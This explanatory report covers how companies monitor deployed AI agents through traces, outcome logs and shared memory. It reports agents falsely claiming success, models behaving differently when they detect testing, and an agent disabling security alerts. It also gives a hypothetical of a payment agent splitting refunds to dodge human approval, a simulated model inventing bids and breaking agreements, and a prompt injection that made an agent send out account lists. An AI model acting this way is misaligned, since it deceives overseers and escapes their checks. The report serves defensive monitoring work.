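# Monitoring deployed AI agents with traces, outcome logs and shared memory

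## What deployed agents are and what can be recorded about them

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, a software tool carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software, change database entries and send money, and they often run several agents as a team. Monitoring means measuring what these agents do after release, continuously or at intervals, to notice when something is wrong. Companies can use step-by-step traces of what an agent did, logs of what its actions led to, and the memory that agents share. Researchers disagree about how much harmful behaviour any of these records can reveal.

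A language model by itself produces only text. The software around it, called the scaffold, turns that text into action. When the model writes a request in an agreed format, such as a request to look up an order, the scaffold runs the lookup and adds the result to the model's next input. The scaffold also supplies the standing instructions, determines which tools the model can use, and ends the loop of requests and results. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses much the same definition in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). It describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that gives the model tools for "a range of discretionary actions", sometimes with little or no human oversight. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, replied to NIST that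 the term "AI agent" does not yet have a rigorous, settled definition.

The scaffold matters for monitoring because the instructions, requests and results all pass through it. A company that controls the scaffold can copy them into a log. That log would not include the computation inside the model, which does not pass through the scaffold.

### Why tests before release leave a gap

Testing agents before release catches many faults, but it can miss rare ones because an agent may act differently when given the same task twice. Suppose an agent sends money to the wrong person in one refund out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 refunds would miss the fault about nine times in ten, but a shop that handles 5,000 refunds a day would see it every other day on average. Customers also write things that no tester thought of. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can put a model in every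 possible environment, so developers rely on proxies.

An agent's surroundings change as well, so one that passed its tests in March may be working with a different payment tool in June. The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) quotes practitioners who struggle to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to check new features before they go live.

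A further difficulty is that models increasingly notice when they are being tested. In November 2026 the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' behaviour in a safety test about respecting warnings with their behaviour in similar real sessions, taken from anonymised records of the company's coding agent. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the figures. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their written reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, against 4.6% to 23.5% of real sessions. Their assumptions about the test's purpose seem to have mattered most. They succeeded in 61.3% of the runs in which they guessed the true aim, compared with 22.8% of those in which they supposed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions.

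The models misbehaved more often in the test than in real use, the opposite of what most people would have expected. OpenAI found that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the test was of some use for ranking models. But it was a poor guide to how often any one model would misbehave, which operators need to know. The comparison covered only six models, and its test cases only roughly matched real ones.

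### One refund, step by step

A retailer might handle refunds with three agents that share a memory. A triage agent reads incoming messages, a policy agent checks them against the refund rules, and a payment agent sends the money.

| Moment | What happens | What the retailer can record |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A customer writes that a £60 kettle arrived cracked | The message, and the full prompt that the scaffold builds around it |
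| Triage | The triage agent treats the message as a refund request and looks up the order | The model's output, any visible reasoning it writes before acting, the tool call and the tool result |
| Memory read | The triage agent fetches what the team has stored about this customer | The query and the items it returned, among them "refund to card ending 1182" |
| Policy check | The policy agent finds the order eligible and stores a note of its finding | The version of the rules it read, its output, and the memory write |
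| Approval | A member of staff approves, since refunds above £50 need a person | Who approved, when, and what the screen displayed |
| Payment | The payment agent reads both notes and calls the payment service, which reports success | The memory read, the tool call with its amount and card number, the tool result |
| Final state | The order stands as "refunded" and £60 has left the retailer's account | The order entry and the account balance, read from those systems directly |
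| Nine days later | The customer complains that no money came, having cancelled card 1182 in the spring | The complaint, provided that someone links it to the refund |

Telemetry is all the data that the software records automatically while it runs. The trace of this refund is the ordered record of the run, from the first prompt to the entry "refunded". It consists of linked spans, each of which is one timed step, such as a model call or the call to the payment service. The terms "trace" and "span" come from ordinary web software, where open standards already define a format for them. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents need fuller traces than web services do. Programmers largely decide in advance what the components of a conventional service can send each other, but in an agent team the model writes much of that content anew on every run. A trace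 without the inputs and outputs of each step therefore omits the part most likely to have gone wrong.

The trace doesn't include the complaint, because the run ended nine days before the complaint arrived. An outcome log links an agent's action to what later happened because of it, in this case a particular payment to a particular complaint. Someone has to make the link, for instance by storing the refund's identifier with the complaint. Otherwise, the retailer has the complaint in one database and a record of a successful payment in another, with nothing to connect them.

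Observability is how well someone can work out what a system did, and why, from the recorded data. The kettle refund is highly observable if an investigator can trace the complaint to the payment, the payment to the stored card number, and the card number to the conversation in which the triage agent wrote it down. If the retailer kept only status codes, the investigator would see that the payment succeeded and have no reason to look further.

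Wang and colleagues describe an easy case and a hard one. The easy case is their own refund example, in which a policy agent approves a refund but labels one field "reason" where the payment interface expects "refund reason code". Any engineer could find this fault, because the log contains a warning and then an error when the interface rejects the call. In the hard case, the user of a medical scheduling agent wants to keep an existing appointment until a new one is certain, but the agent cancels the old appointment first and then finds no free slot. Every tool call may report success, and the only fault is the order of the calls. A monitor (a rule, statistical test, model or person that reads telemetry and raises alerts) would need the user's request to detect that fault.

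A company can record more than the table lists. Wang and colleagues recommend checkpoints, which are snapshots of an agent's memory and surroundings, so that engineers can return the system to a sound state and replay what followed. They also recommend recording data from inside the model, such as the scores it assigns to each possible next word. This data is available mainly to companies that run a model on their own machines, since a retailer that rents one over the internet usually gets only the text.

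### Memory that agents share

The note about card 1182 was stored in a memory layer, which is storage outside the model that agents read from and write to across sessions. The word "memory" has several meanings, and the differences matter when memory is used as evidence. *Agent memory*, from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), an industry body, separates the saved state of an unfinished job from knowledge meant to influence later jobs. A refund paused for approval needs its saved state only until it resumes. The card number is knowledge meant for later jobs, and it continued to influence payments after it was no longer true.

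An investigator wants to know such a note's provenance, meaning who wrote it, when, and from what sources. The customer may once have asked for every refund to go to that card, or the triage agent may have inferred this from a single purchase. The stored text may be identical in both cases, and AAIF warns that storing an agent's inference alongside approved instructions can give it more authority than it deserves. When agents build notes from earlier notes, the chain back to the original is called the note's lineage.

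Some developers call a memory layer of this kind a "memory mesh", a term with no settled meaning. Mem0, a company that sells memory software, uses it for a central store shared by all of a customer's agents. *Building a CRDT-replicated memory mesh for AI agents*, by the developer nicolasprimeau, uses it for copies of a memory synchronized by a data structure that merges separate edits. In *Mesh Memory Protocol* (Xu, 2026), agents have no common store, and each keeps its own memory. Each agent judges incoming items field by field and stores only its own reworked version, with pointers back to the items it came from. A monitor therefore has one store to inspect in Mem0's design and one per agent in Xu's. Below, "memory mesh" means any memory layer through which several agents exchange and reuse stored items.

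### What counts as monitoring

The NIST report is the fullest official attempt to organise this field. In it, Rao and colleagues define the post-deployment period as the time after a system enters at least partial working operation, and monitoring as any type of measurement during that period, continuous or not, including tracking, evaluation, data collection and information gathering. They cover only the system and the components it directly interacts with, not wider economic and social trends. They propose six categories, and the last column below shows where harmful behaviour by an agent would fall.

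| Category | NIST's question | Concerns harmful behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Yes, where a fault hurts someone |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Rarely; mostly speed and downtime |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | In part, for example flattery or manipulative design |
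| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Yes; also covers deception by the system itself |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Yes, where the breach harms someone |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Yes, though the harm may be too diffuse to appear in any single run |

The categories come from three workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers, all dating from June 2025 or earlier. NIST says about 200 outside experts took part in the workshops, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. An appendix gives total attendance as "over 250", but its figures for the three sessions (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. Nobody recorded the sessions, so two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks from notes. The categories are a good guide to what practitioners found difficult at that time, but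 they include no measurement of how often monitoring catches anything.

Rao and colleagues say little about harmful behaviour. They list deceptive behaviour under security, as the only barrier specific to that category, and support it with two papers and a participant's question about systems that try to subvert their own monitoring. The security heading also groups attackers who break into an agent with agents that mislead their operators, although the two problems require different evidence.

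### Four kinds of harm

Harm from deployed agents can start in four ways. The kettle refund went wrong through honest error, because the agents were doing their job with an outdated fact. Misuse starts with the user, as when a customer sends in a photograph of somebody else's broken kettle. Prompt injection is manipulation by outside content that the agent reads as it works. For example, a document attached to a claim might contain hidden instructions to pay a different account, and the customer who forwarded it may not know they are there. In the fourth case, nobody tricks the agent and its facts are right, but it pursues something its operator did not want. A payment agent told to close cases quickly might split a £60 refund into two of £30 so that neither needs a person's approval.

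Any of the four can send money to the wrong place, but each needs its own remedy. The retailer would correct the stored fact, block the customer, filter what the agent reads, or withdraw the agent. NIST lists attacks through hostile data separately from uncompromised models that "otherwise pursue misaligned objectives". Such distinctions affect what officials count. Guidance that NIST and two US security agencies published in October 2026 treats actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, and so excludes them from its definition of a control incident. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security company objects because the distinction does not help the victim of an injected agent.

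Some agent behaviour is hard to classify. Infobae reports a case inside OpenAI in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications and switched off security alerts. It may have misread the instruction or disregarded oversight, and the action alone does not show which. Monitors therefore look for more than broken rules. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says effective monitoring can detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies.

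There are four views on how to detect harm by deployed agents, and most authors hold more than one. Advocates of traces want a record of every step, because a result alone rarely explains what went wrong or lets anyone intervene before the damage is done. Advocates of outcome logs prefer to track the effects of an agent's actions, because a run can look faultless in the trace and still leave a customer without their money. Advocates of shared memory argue that harm in a team of agents often spreads when one agent stores something and another trusts it, so investigators need to know where each item came from. Sceptics expect all these records to miss serious harm. They can cite *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, in which Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested the most advanced models and found that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster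 than they had expected.

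## The case for recording every step an agent takes

People who favour full traces argue that a good result does not show that the agent reached it in an acceptable way. Suppose the retailer's agents send the right £60 refund to the right customer. The policy agent may have checked the refund rules first, or it may have skipped them and approved the claim anyway. An agent that skips the rules will also approve the next false claim. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues at length that checking the final answer does not show which evidence supported each claim, whether the tool calls were justified, whether the memory items deserved trust, or which step caused a failure.

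A bad result may not show what caused it. Engineers writing for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), an open-source industry body, reported in August 2026 that their agents repeat themselves, run up costs, or produce plausible output that is subtly wrong, rather than crashing with a helpful error message. Langfuse (2024), a seller of tracing software, points out that two runs that start from the same customer message can also diverge because the agent received different instructions, documents or memory items. An engineer who has only the message and the result cannot tell what differed.

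A monitor that reads each step of a trace as it happens can also hold a payment before the money is sent. When three agents share a job, the trace shows which of them first recorded the wrong card number, so the retailer can fix that agent rather than the one that made the payment.

### How software builds a trace

Engineers instrument the scaffold by adding code that opens a span just before each step and closes it just after. Each span carries an identifier for the whole run, its own identifier, and that of its parent, the span that started it. Viewing software uses the parent identifiers to rebuild the run as a tree. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for telemetry, shows the usual structure in *Inside the LLM Call*. The agent has a top span, with one child span for each model call and one for each tool call.

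When agents run as separate services, the calling agent has to send the identifiers of the run and its own span with its request. The receiving service then attaches its spans to the caller's span. If a service drops the identifiers, the retailer ends up with two partial traces and no recorded link between the decision and the payment. The same problem arises with outside tools. Agents reach many of these through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, and OpenTelemetry has draft rules for carrying the identifiers across MCP calls.

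A trace of the kettle refund might look like this, with a few model calls left out. The times and tool names are invented.

| Span | Parent | Start (min:s) | Data kept by default | Extra data with content capture on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `invoke_workflow refund` | none | 0:00 | Total time, no error | None |
| 2. `invoke_agent triage` | 1 | 0:00 | Agent's name and version | Standing instructions |
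| 3. `chat` | 2 | 0:00 | Model's name, word counts | Customer's message, model's reply |
| 4. `execute_tool look_up_order` | 2 | 0:02 | Duration, no error | Order number, order details |
| 5. `retrieval customer_notes` | 2 | 0:03 | Name of the store | "Refund to card ending 1182" |
| 6. `invoke_agent policy` | 1 | 0:05 | Agent's name and version | Standing instructions |
| 7. `execute_tool store_note` | 6 | 0:09 | Duration, no error | "Eligible: arrived damaged" |
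| 8. `staff_approval` (the retailer's own span) | 1 | 0:10 | Wait of five minutes | Approver, contents of the screen |
| 9. `invoke_agent payment` | 1 | 5:10 | Agent's name and version | Standing instructions |
| 10. `execute_tool send_refund` | 9 | 5:14 | Duration, no error | £60, card ending 1182 |

The last column matters most here, but it is empty by default. OpenTelemetry's guide explains that the software records prompts and tool arguments only if someone turns on content capture, because they can contain sensitive data. With the default settings, the retailer's trace would show ten successful steps but not the card number. The argument for full traces therefore depends on capturing content, which brings privacy problems.

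OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI, the source of most span names in the table, are still unfinished. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reported in June that the project had moved them to their own repository. Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that on 21 August the repository was still marked "Development" and had no official release. The conventions have nevertheless grown quickly. Five successive versions added details of tool calls, rules for MCP, a span for retrieving documents, and a span for a workflow that contains several agents, according to a list by Greptime (2026), a database company.

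Quick growth makes monitoring harder because names change. One of those versions replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. A monitor that searches for the new name will miss data that use the old one, without raising an error. *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026), which draws on work at the monitoring company Datadog, describes teams that believed they were sending data in the newer format when they were sending older or non-standard data. OpenInference, a tool whose name sounds widely compatible, did not use the generative AI fields at all.

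Instrumentation also records only what passes through it. Boyu Wang, who writes for a company that sells a gateway between agents and models, notes that a gateway captures model traffic but misses planning, retrieval and tool use inside the application. Engineers have to instrument those parts separately. According to OpenTelemetry (2026), this means finding places in each agent framework to attach the code, matching the framework's operations to the conventions, testing the result, and maintaining it as the framework changes.

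### What influenced a decision and what supported it

Even a complete trace shows only the order of an agent's steps, not whether one led to another. In the table, the number 1182 appears in the memory read and again in the payment. Most readers will assume the agent took the number from memory, but the customer's message may also have contained it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose to fill this gap by turning the trace into a graph with two main kinds of node. Evidence units are items whose content someone can compare, such as a message, a tool's output, a memory item or a final answer. Execution units are events with an actor and a start and end time, such as a tool call or a memory read. A log usually puts a tool call and its output on one line, whereas the graph splits them into two nodes. Formally, the graph is *G = (V, E, τ, λ, α)*, where *V* is the set of nodes, *E* is the set of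 edges, *τ* gives each node its type, *λ* gives each edge its label, and *α* attaches details such as times. Two nodes can have several edges between them, since a document may have both influenced a claim and justified it.

There are nine labels, and they differ in how anyone could come to know that an edge belongs in the graph.

| Label | Meaning | How someone establishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The scaffold supplied this item to this step | The log |
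| Generate | This step produced this item | The log |
| Update | This item replaced an earlier one in the same place | The log, if the store keeps versions; otherwise inference |
| Trigger | Without this item or event, the step would not have happened | The log, if software starts the step automatically; otherwise reruns |
| Depend-on | Without this item or step, the later step would have gone differently | Reruns, or software that tracks how information flows |
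| Derive | This content is a reworking of that content | Comparison of the two, or the agent's own report |
| Support | This content, taken as given, justifies that claim or step | A reviewer's judgement, or the agent's own report |
| Contradict | The two contents cannot both hold | A reviewer's judgement, or the agent's own report |
| Invalidate | Later evidence of equal or greater authority makes this item or step unusable | A reviewer's judgement, or the agent's own report |

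The difference between Trigger and Support is easiest to see in a case where the two don't match. A customer, Ms Khan, asks why her £35 toaster is a day late. The retailer refunds only goods that are faulty or that the customer has sent back. The shared memory holds a false note that Ms Khan threatened legal action last year, because the triage agent filed another customer's threat under her name. The payment agent reads the note and refunds the £35. No member of staff sees the refund because it is below £50.

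The log of this run contains a Use edge from the model's decision to the note, but it would contain the same edge if the agent had read the note and ignored it. To test whether the note led to the payment, an engineer reruns the case with and without the note, using a dummy payment service so that no real money is sent. Agents vary from run to run, so the engineer repeats each version several times. If the agent keeps paying when the note is present and stops when it is absent, the engineer can add a Trigger edge from the note to the payment.

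A reviewer then checks whether the note supports the refund, which requires that the toaster is faulty or has been returned. The reviewer assumes the note is true and asks whether it would show that either condition is met. A threat of legal action shows neither, so the graph has no Support edge, even though the false memory caused the refund.

A note can support a refund even if the note is false, because the test for support takes its content as given. If this note had falsely recorded that the toaster had come back, it would have supported the refund. When a member of staff discovers the mix-up, the correction gets a Contradict edge to the note and an Invalidate edge that marks the note as unusable. The note stays in the record, so an auditor can later see that it led to the payment and that it was wrong.

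Wang, Zhang and colleagues also define a reduced graph, the evidence view, for people who only want to check justification. It keeps the Support, Contradict, Invalidate and Derive edges and drops the other five kinds. It also adds "candidate" edges wherever content could have flowed from an item to a claim but nobody has yet judged whether it supports the claim. Many runs share the same evidence view, so nobody can reconstruct what the agent did from it. Before the correction, Ms Khan's payment would drop out of the view, and the note would appear only as a possible contributor to the agent's reply. A system that checks citations could therefore look thorough but miss the payment.

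Under this framework, an ordinary log of steps already yields the Use and Generate edges, and finer logging, even down to single words, cannot yield Depend-on or Support. Wang, Zhang and colleagues therefore advise companies to log each step and spend the rest of the budget on tools for rerunning cases and on written rules for reviewers. They also warn against inferring causes from the agent's written reasoning, since a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on a memory it never mentions.

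The advice rests on analysis, because nobody has yet tested the whole scheme. The researchers gathered the survey's 71 works by following citations from 15 starting points, and classified them without an independent second reader. None of the benchmarks they catalogued evaluates the complete chain from source to action. It is also unknown how consistently two reviewers would draw the graph of a real refund, or how much effort it would take them.

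### Recording from outside the agent

Instrumented scaffolds also do not record programs that an agent starts indirectly. If a coding agent runs a shell script that starts other programs, the scaffold's log shows only a successful call to run the script. A conventional security tool on the same machine records that a program wrote to a file, but not what the agent was trying to do.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records an agent's activity at two boundaries the agent has to cross. The first is the network boundary between the agent and its model. AgentSight attaches to the functions that encrypt and decrypt traffic, such as those in the OpenSSL library, and copies the prompts and replies in readable form. The second is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which every program must use to open a file, start another program or connect to a server. AgentSight monitors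 both boundaries through eBPF, a Linux facility that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel. The agent's own code stays unchanged, so a new version of the agent framework does not break the recording.

The software then has to join two streams, one of words and one of system events, and it uses three kinds of clue:

- Descent: it follows each new program back to the one that started it, and so keeps the agent's programs apart from everything else on the machine.
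- Timing: it links a model's reply to events in a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- Matching text: it looks for file names, web addresses and commands from the reply in the system events that follow.

A second language model, with instructions to act as a security analyst, reads the joined record and returns an explanation with a confidence score.

Zheng and colleagues tried this on three cases. In the first, a coding agent had to download and build a program, and the program's instructions pointed to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt claimed that the build required sending the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server, so the agent read the list and sent it. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model gave the run a high attack score because the agent's actions did not fit its stated goal. In the second case, a research agent kept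 calling a search tool with the same wrong arguments, and the second model identified the loop. In the third, a team of six coding agents produced 3,153 events after merging. The record showed agents waiting on one another and retrying because they had locked the same files.

Recording slowed the agent by an average of 2.9% over three programming tasks, each run three times. The slowdown ranged from 0.4% when the agent compiled a project to 4.9% when it wrote code, so "below 3%" describes the average, not every task. These figures cover only running time. Zheng and colleagues don't report the cost of the second model's analysis, which they call a key challenge.

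The three cases show that the method can work, but Zheng and colleagues report neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate, so we don't know how often it does. They also go too far in saying that the joined signals definitively establish causation. A file that opens 200 milliseconds after a model's reply may belong to a job that began earlier, and only a rerun could show whether the reply caused it. The retailer would gain little from the method, because Ms Khan's refund went out through an ordinary call to a payment service and nothing was unusual at the level of files and programs. Recording from outside the agent suits agents that run commands on a company's own machines. The basic technique is now easier to obtain because OpenTelemetry released version 1.0 of an eBPF recorder for Linux programs on 30 October 2026.

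### Who keeps traces and who checks them

Most teams that run agents say they keep some record of what the agents do. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* reports a public survey that drew 1,340 responses between 18 November and 2 December 2025. In that survey, 89% of respondents said they had some form of observability for their agents, and 62% said they had traces detailed enough to inspect single steps and tool calls. Among those with agents in production, the figures were 94% and 71.5%.

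These figures are probably overestimates for companies in general. LangChain sells a tracing product, respondents chose whether to answer, 63% of them worked in technology, and about half worked in companies with fewer than 100 people.

Far fewer respondents examined what they had recorded. Of those with agents in production, 44.8% ran evaluations on live runs, and 22.8% ran no evaluations at all. If the tracing and evaluation percentages share the same base, at least a quarter of production teams keep full traces without scoring live runs. The evaluations mostly covered quality, factual accuracy and adherence to guidelines, so the share of teams checking for harm may be lower still, although some companies may use security tools for that.

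The CNCF engineers' agents run hundreds of sessions a day, too many to read, so software checks each finished trace for its duration, cost, number of tool calls, errors and loops. People read only the sessions it flags. This is a sensible way to find runaway costs, which the engineers treat as their best early warning of a fault. But the session that handled Ms Khan's refund was short and cheap, with no errors or loops, so the software would not have flagged it. To catch it, a monitor would have to read the content and compare it with the refund rules, and experiments have to establish how accurately monitors do this. OpenTelemetry's conventions include a standard place to store a verdict on a run, but, as Boyu Wang stresses, some other system has to reach the verdict.

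### Volume and cost

The practical objection to recording every step is that full traces are large. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, an older version of the conventions, cites both data size and privacy as reasons why companies must be able to turn off content capture. Agents make the problem worse because each model call receives the history of the run so far, and a trace with full content stores that history again at every call. If a run has *n* calls and each adds *k* words, the trace holds *kn(n + 1)/2* words. A coding session with 40 calls that add 1,000 words each would generate 40,000 words of new text, but its trace would store 820,000. A company can avoid most of this by storing each message once and pointing to it afterwards, though this makes the system more complicated.

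Another way to save is to keep traces of only some runs. The simplest method picks a random share of runs as they start, before anyone knows how they will turn out. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists what should be available when that choice is made: the operation type, the provider, the model, and the server's address and port. None of these indicates whether the run will harm anyone. If a shop's agents misdirected a refund every other day and the shop kept 1% of its traces, it would keep a trace of a misdirected refund about once every 200 days.

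Choosing after the run has finished works better, because the software can keep every run that failed or cost too much. But it has to hold all the spans in memory until then. It also discards harmful runs that look like normal work, such as those involving Ms Khan's refund or the medical appointment that an agent cancelled too early. If the company also kept a small random share of ordinary runs, it could estimate how much its rules miss. The tools for this are still developing, and Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* for July 2026 notes a new component for dynamic sampling.

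A company could instead decide by what is at stake, keeping every run that moves money and sampling those that only look things up. This is probably the best rule for the retailer, but it should also keep every run that writes to shared memory. The run in which the triage agent misfiled the legal threat moved no money, yet without its trace the retailer could show only that the note caused the payment, not how the note came to exist.

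Some telemetry is lost by design. The CNCF engineers insist that an agent should never wait for the trace to reach storage, so their software sends spans in batches in the background. If storage fails, they lose telemetry but the agents keep running. That suits a service that must stay up. For payments, the retailer might prefer that the agent stop when it cannot record what it is about to do.

The same question applies to how long a company keeps its records. It might keep the full content for a week and the default data for a year, which would cut its storage sharply. But the customer with the cracked kettle complained nine days after the refund. Under that policy, the retailer would still have a record of the ten successful steps, but it would have already deleted the card number.

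## The case for tracking what agents' actions lead to

The retailer learned from the customer, not from its trace, that the kettle refund had failed. People who favour outcome logs cite cases like this one. They argue that harm is a change in the world, such as money in the wrong account or an appointment that no longer exists, so the most direct way to find it is to look for the change. Someone who checks a bank balance does not have to trust the agent's report of what it did or understand how it made its decision. The check works the same way whether the agent made a mistake, followed hidden instructions or misled its operator, as long as the agent cannot falsify the balance.

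In *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents*, published by the software company Salesforce, Banerjee imagines an agent that tells a customer it has processed a refund. The customer leaves satisfied, but the agent never called the refund tool and the invoice is still open. Because the model decides on each run whether to call a tool, two runs with the same code and prompt can both report a refund when only one issued it. Banerjee therefore wants evaluators to check the billing system instead of rereading the conversation.

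Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an outcome in much the same way, as the final state of the agent's surroundings at the end of a test. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. Anthropic advises that grading what an agent produced is often better than grading the path it took, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee. *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents* (2025) proposes outcome-based measures for agents in any field and tries them on four kinds of simulated agent. It highlights goal completion, autonomy and return on investment, which concern an agent's usefulness more than harm.

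Banerjee and Anthropic seem to go as far as anyone in this debate in favoring outcomes, but neither would rely on outcomes alone. Banerjee calls a correct final state necessary but not sufficient, since an agent might refund the right invoice but also change another customer's record. Anthropic also recommends reading transcripts. Both differ from the advocates of traces mainly in what they would check first.

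Their definition of an outcome is also too narrow for the kettle refund. A check of the final state would have found nothing wrong, because the failure became visible only when the customer complained. An outcome log therefore needs to record both the state of the retailer's systems straight after the run and what happens to the customer afterwards.

### How a company builds an outcome log

An entry for the kettle refund might look like this. The details are invented.

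| Part of the entry | Content | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Refund 7731 | The retailer's software, which passes it to the payment service and the complaints form |
| Decision | Pay £60 to the card ending 1182 | The call to the payment service |
| Expected result | The customer has £60 within five days, and no other order changes | A rule that staff wrote in advance |
| State after the run | Order "refunded", £60 gone, no other order changed | A direct query to the order system and the bank |
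| Later events | Day 9: the customer reports that no money came | The complaints database |
| Waiting period | 14 days | A rule that staff wrote in advance |
| Label | Harmful: the money did not reach the customer | A reviewer, on day 10 |
| Baseline | The share of harmful refunds among those that staff handled | The same log, for cases without agents |

Staff should write down the results they expect before they know the actual ones, and those expectations should cover more than the agent's main goal. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a simulated year of competition between vending-machine businesses run by AI models. Claude Opus 5 finished with a record average balance of $11,182, which would have looked excellent in a log of profits. But it had also invented bids from suppliers, broken agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints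 that should have led to refunds. Rigid expectations can also make a good result look like a failure. Anthropic reports that an earlier model, Opus 4.5, failed a flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better solution.

Linking decisions to later events is an old problem in machine learning. *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021) describes how engineers use a shared identifier to join predictions and feedback that arrive at different times. Cloud services now automate the join. According to AWS's *Ingest Ground Truth labels and merge them with predictions*, each label must carry the same identifier as its prediction, and the AWS customer is responsible for making them match. An agent's effects are harder to link because they appear in systems that never received the identifier. For example, someone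 who phones about a missing refund will probably give a name rather than a refund number.

evidueMaker (2026), in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, put this problem to users of a customer-service agent called Fin. One reply explained how to match on the customer instead. The company exports the conversations that the agent closed, along with every contact by email, phone or other chat. It puts email addresses and phone numbers into a single format, then flags anyone who made contact again within 72 hours, and repeats the exercise for seven days. Someone reads a sample of the flagged cases, because some customers will have come back about a new problem. For refunds, the company adds its billing data to the same join.

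The waiting period matters because a result can look good for a moment and then fail. In a stress test for *Incident-Arena* (2026), an agent had to repair a faulty database while an outside process, which it could not reach, put the fault back about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported a fix after a test write happened to succeed in the second before the fault returned. Checks of the outcome caught all 11 false reports. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) addresses the same problem by treating labels as provisional. If later observations contradict a verified completion, the system relabels it as a false completion. If an agent misses a deadline and recovers afterwards, the missed deadline stays on record.

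A longer wait collects more complaints but delays the warning. The monitoring company Arize matches late results to predictions for up to 14 days. That would be long enough for the kettle complaint, but not for a customer who notices the missing £60 on a monthly card statement. With a 14-day wait and 5,000 refunds a day, the agents would make another 70,000 refunds before the first day's labels were final. The retailer can get an earlier warning by comparing refunds of the same age, for instance by comparing complaints made within three days of payment in June with those in May.

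Even with complete labels, a company needs a baseline to tell which outcomes are due to its agents. Complaints may double in January because people return Christmas presents, and a member of staff might also have sent the £60 to the cancelled card. If the retailer sends a random share of refunds to staff and the rest to agents, the January returns and outdated card numbers affect both groups alike, so the difference in their results is due to the agents. Anthropic notes that comparisons of this kind control for other influences but take days or weeks and reveal little about why the results differ. Few companies seem to make such comparisons yet. Rao and colleagues list setting baselines, and thresholds that would trigger a review, among the gaps that practitioners described to NIST.

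### Who records the result

In one published design, an agent can record the outcomes of its own decisions. *Decision Log*, from Agno, which makes software for building agents, describes a store for an agent's decisions, its reasons, the alternatives it considered and its confidence. Two more fields hold what happened later and whether that was good, bad or neutral. In an example from Agno's *Decision Logs*, an agent recommends the Postgres database for a billing service. When the user reports in a later session that the move went smoothly, the agent looks up its earlier decision and records the outcome.

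This is a reasonable way for an agent to learn from experience, but it provides weak evidence about harm. The agent chooses which decisions are important enough to log, and it learns of a result only if a user mentions it. The documented fields don't record who supplied the outcome or when. Agno also adds recent decisions and their outcomes to the agent's instructions, so a wrong entry can influence later work. Developers can instead have their own code write the outcome. For refunds, the retailer should do this, using the result from the bank.

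Agents' reports of success are unreliable because agents often claim success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines failed runs from a test in which agents serve simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. In 45% to 48% of the airline and retail failures, the agent claimed to have completed something that the database did not show. The share was 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, though Advani warns that other differences between the tasks may explain the lower share.

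Another of Advani's tests comes closer to Agno's design, because the agents wrote "success" or "fail" into a database themselves. Among 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, 75.8% were recorded as "success". That figure excludes two types of agent that wrote "success" every time they finished. The models in that test are old, but newer agents have the same fault. In the robot tasks of *RUIBench* (2026), 82.1% of Claude Code's failed runs and 70.9% of Codex's ended with a claim of completion. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 failures. In 35 of them the agent wrote a final report, and each time it stated that it had verified all the requirements. These results don't show that the agents were dishonest. In three of the 35, the agent had noticed a discrepancy but attributed it to something outside its own work, such as a defect in its testing tools.

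Users are a more independent source, but most never respond. Anthropic describes user feedback as sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems. Some companies therefore treat silence as success. Intercom charges $0.99 when a customer confirms that an answer from its Fin agent helped, or leaves without asking for more help. A frustrated customer who gives up usually counts as a success too. Intercom reverses the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation, but that would not cover a customer who emails about the refund instead.

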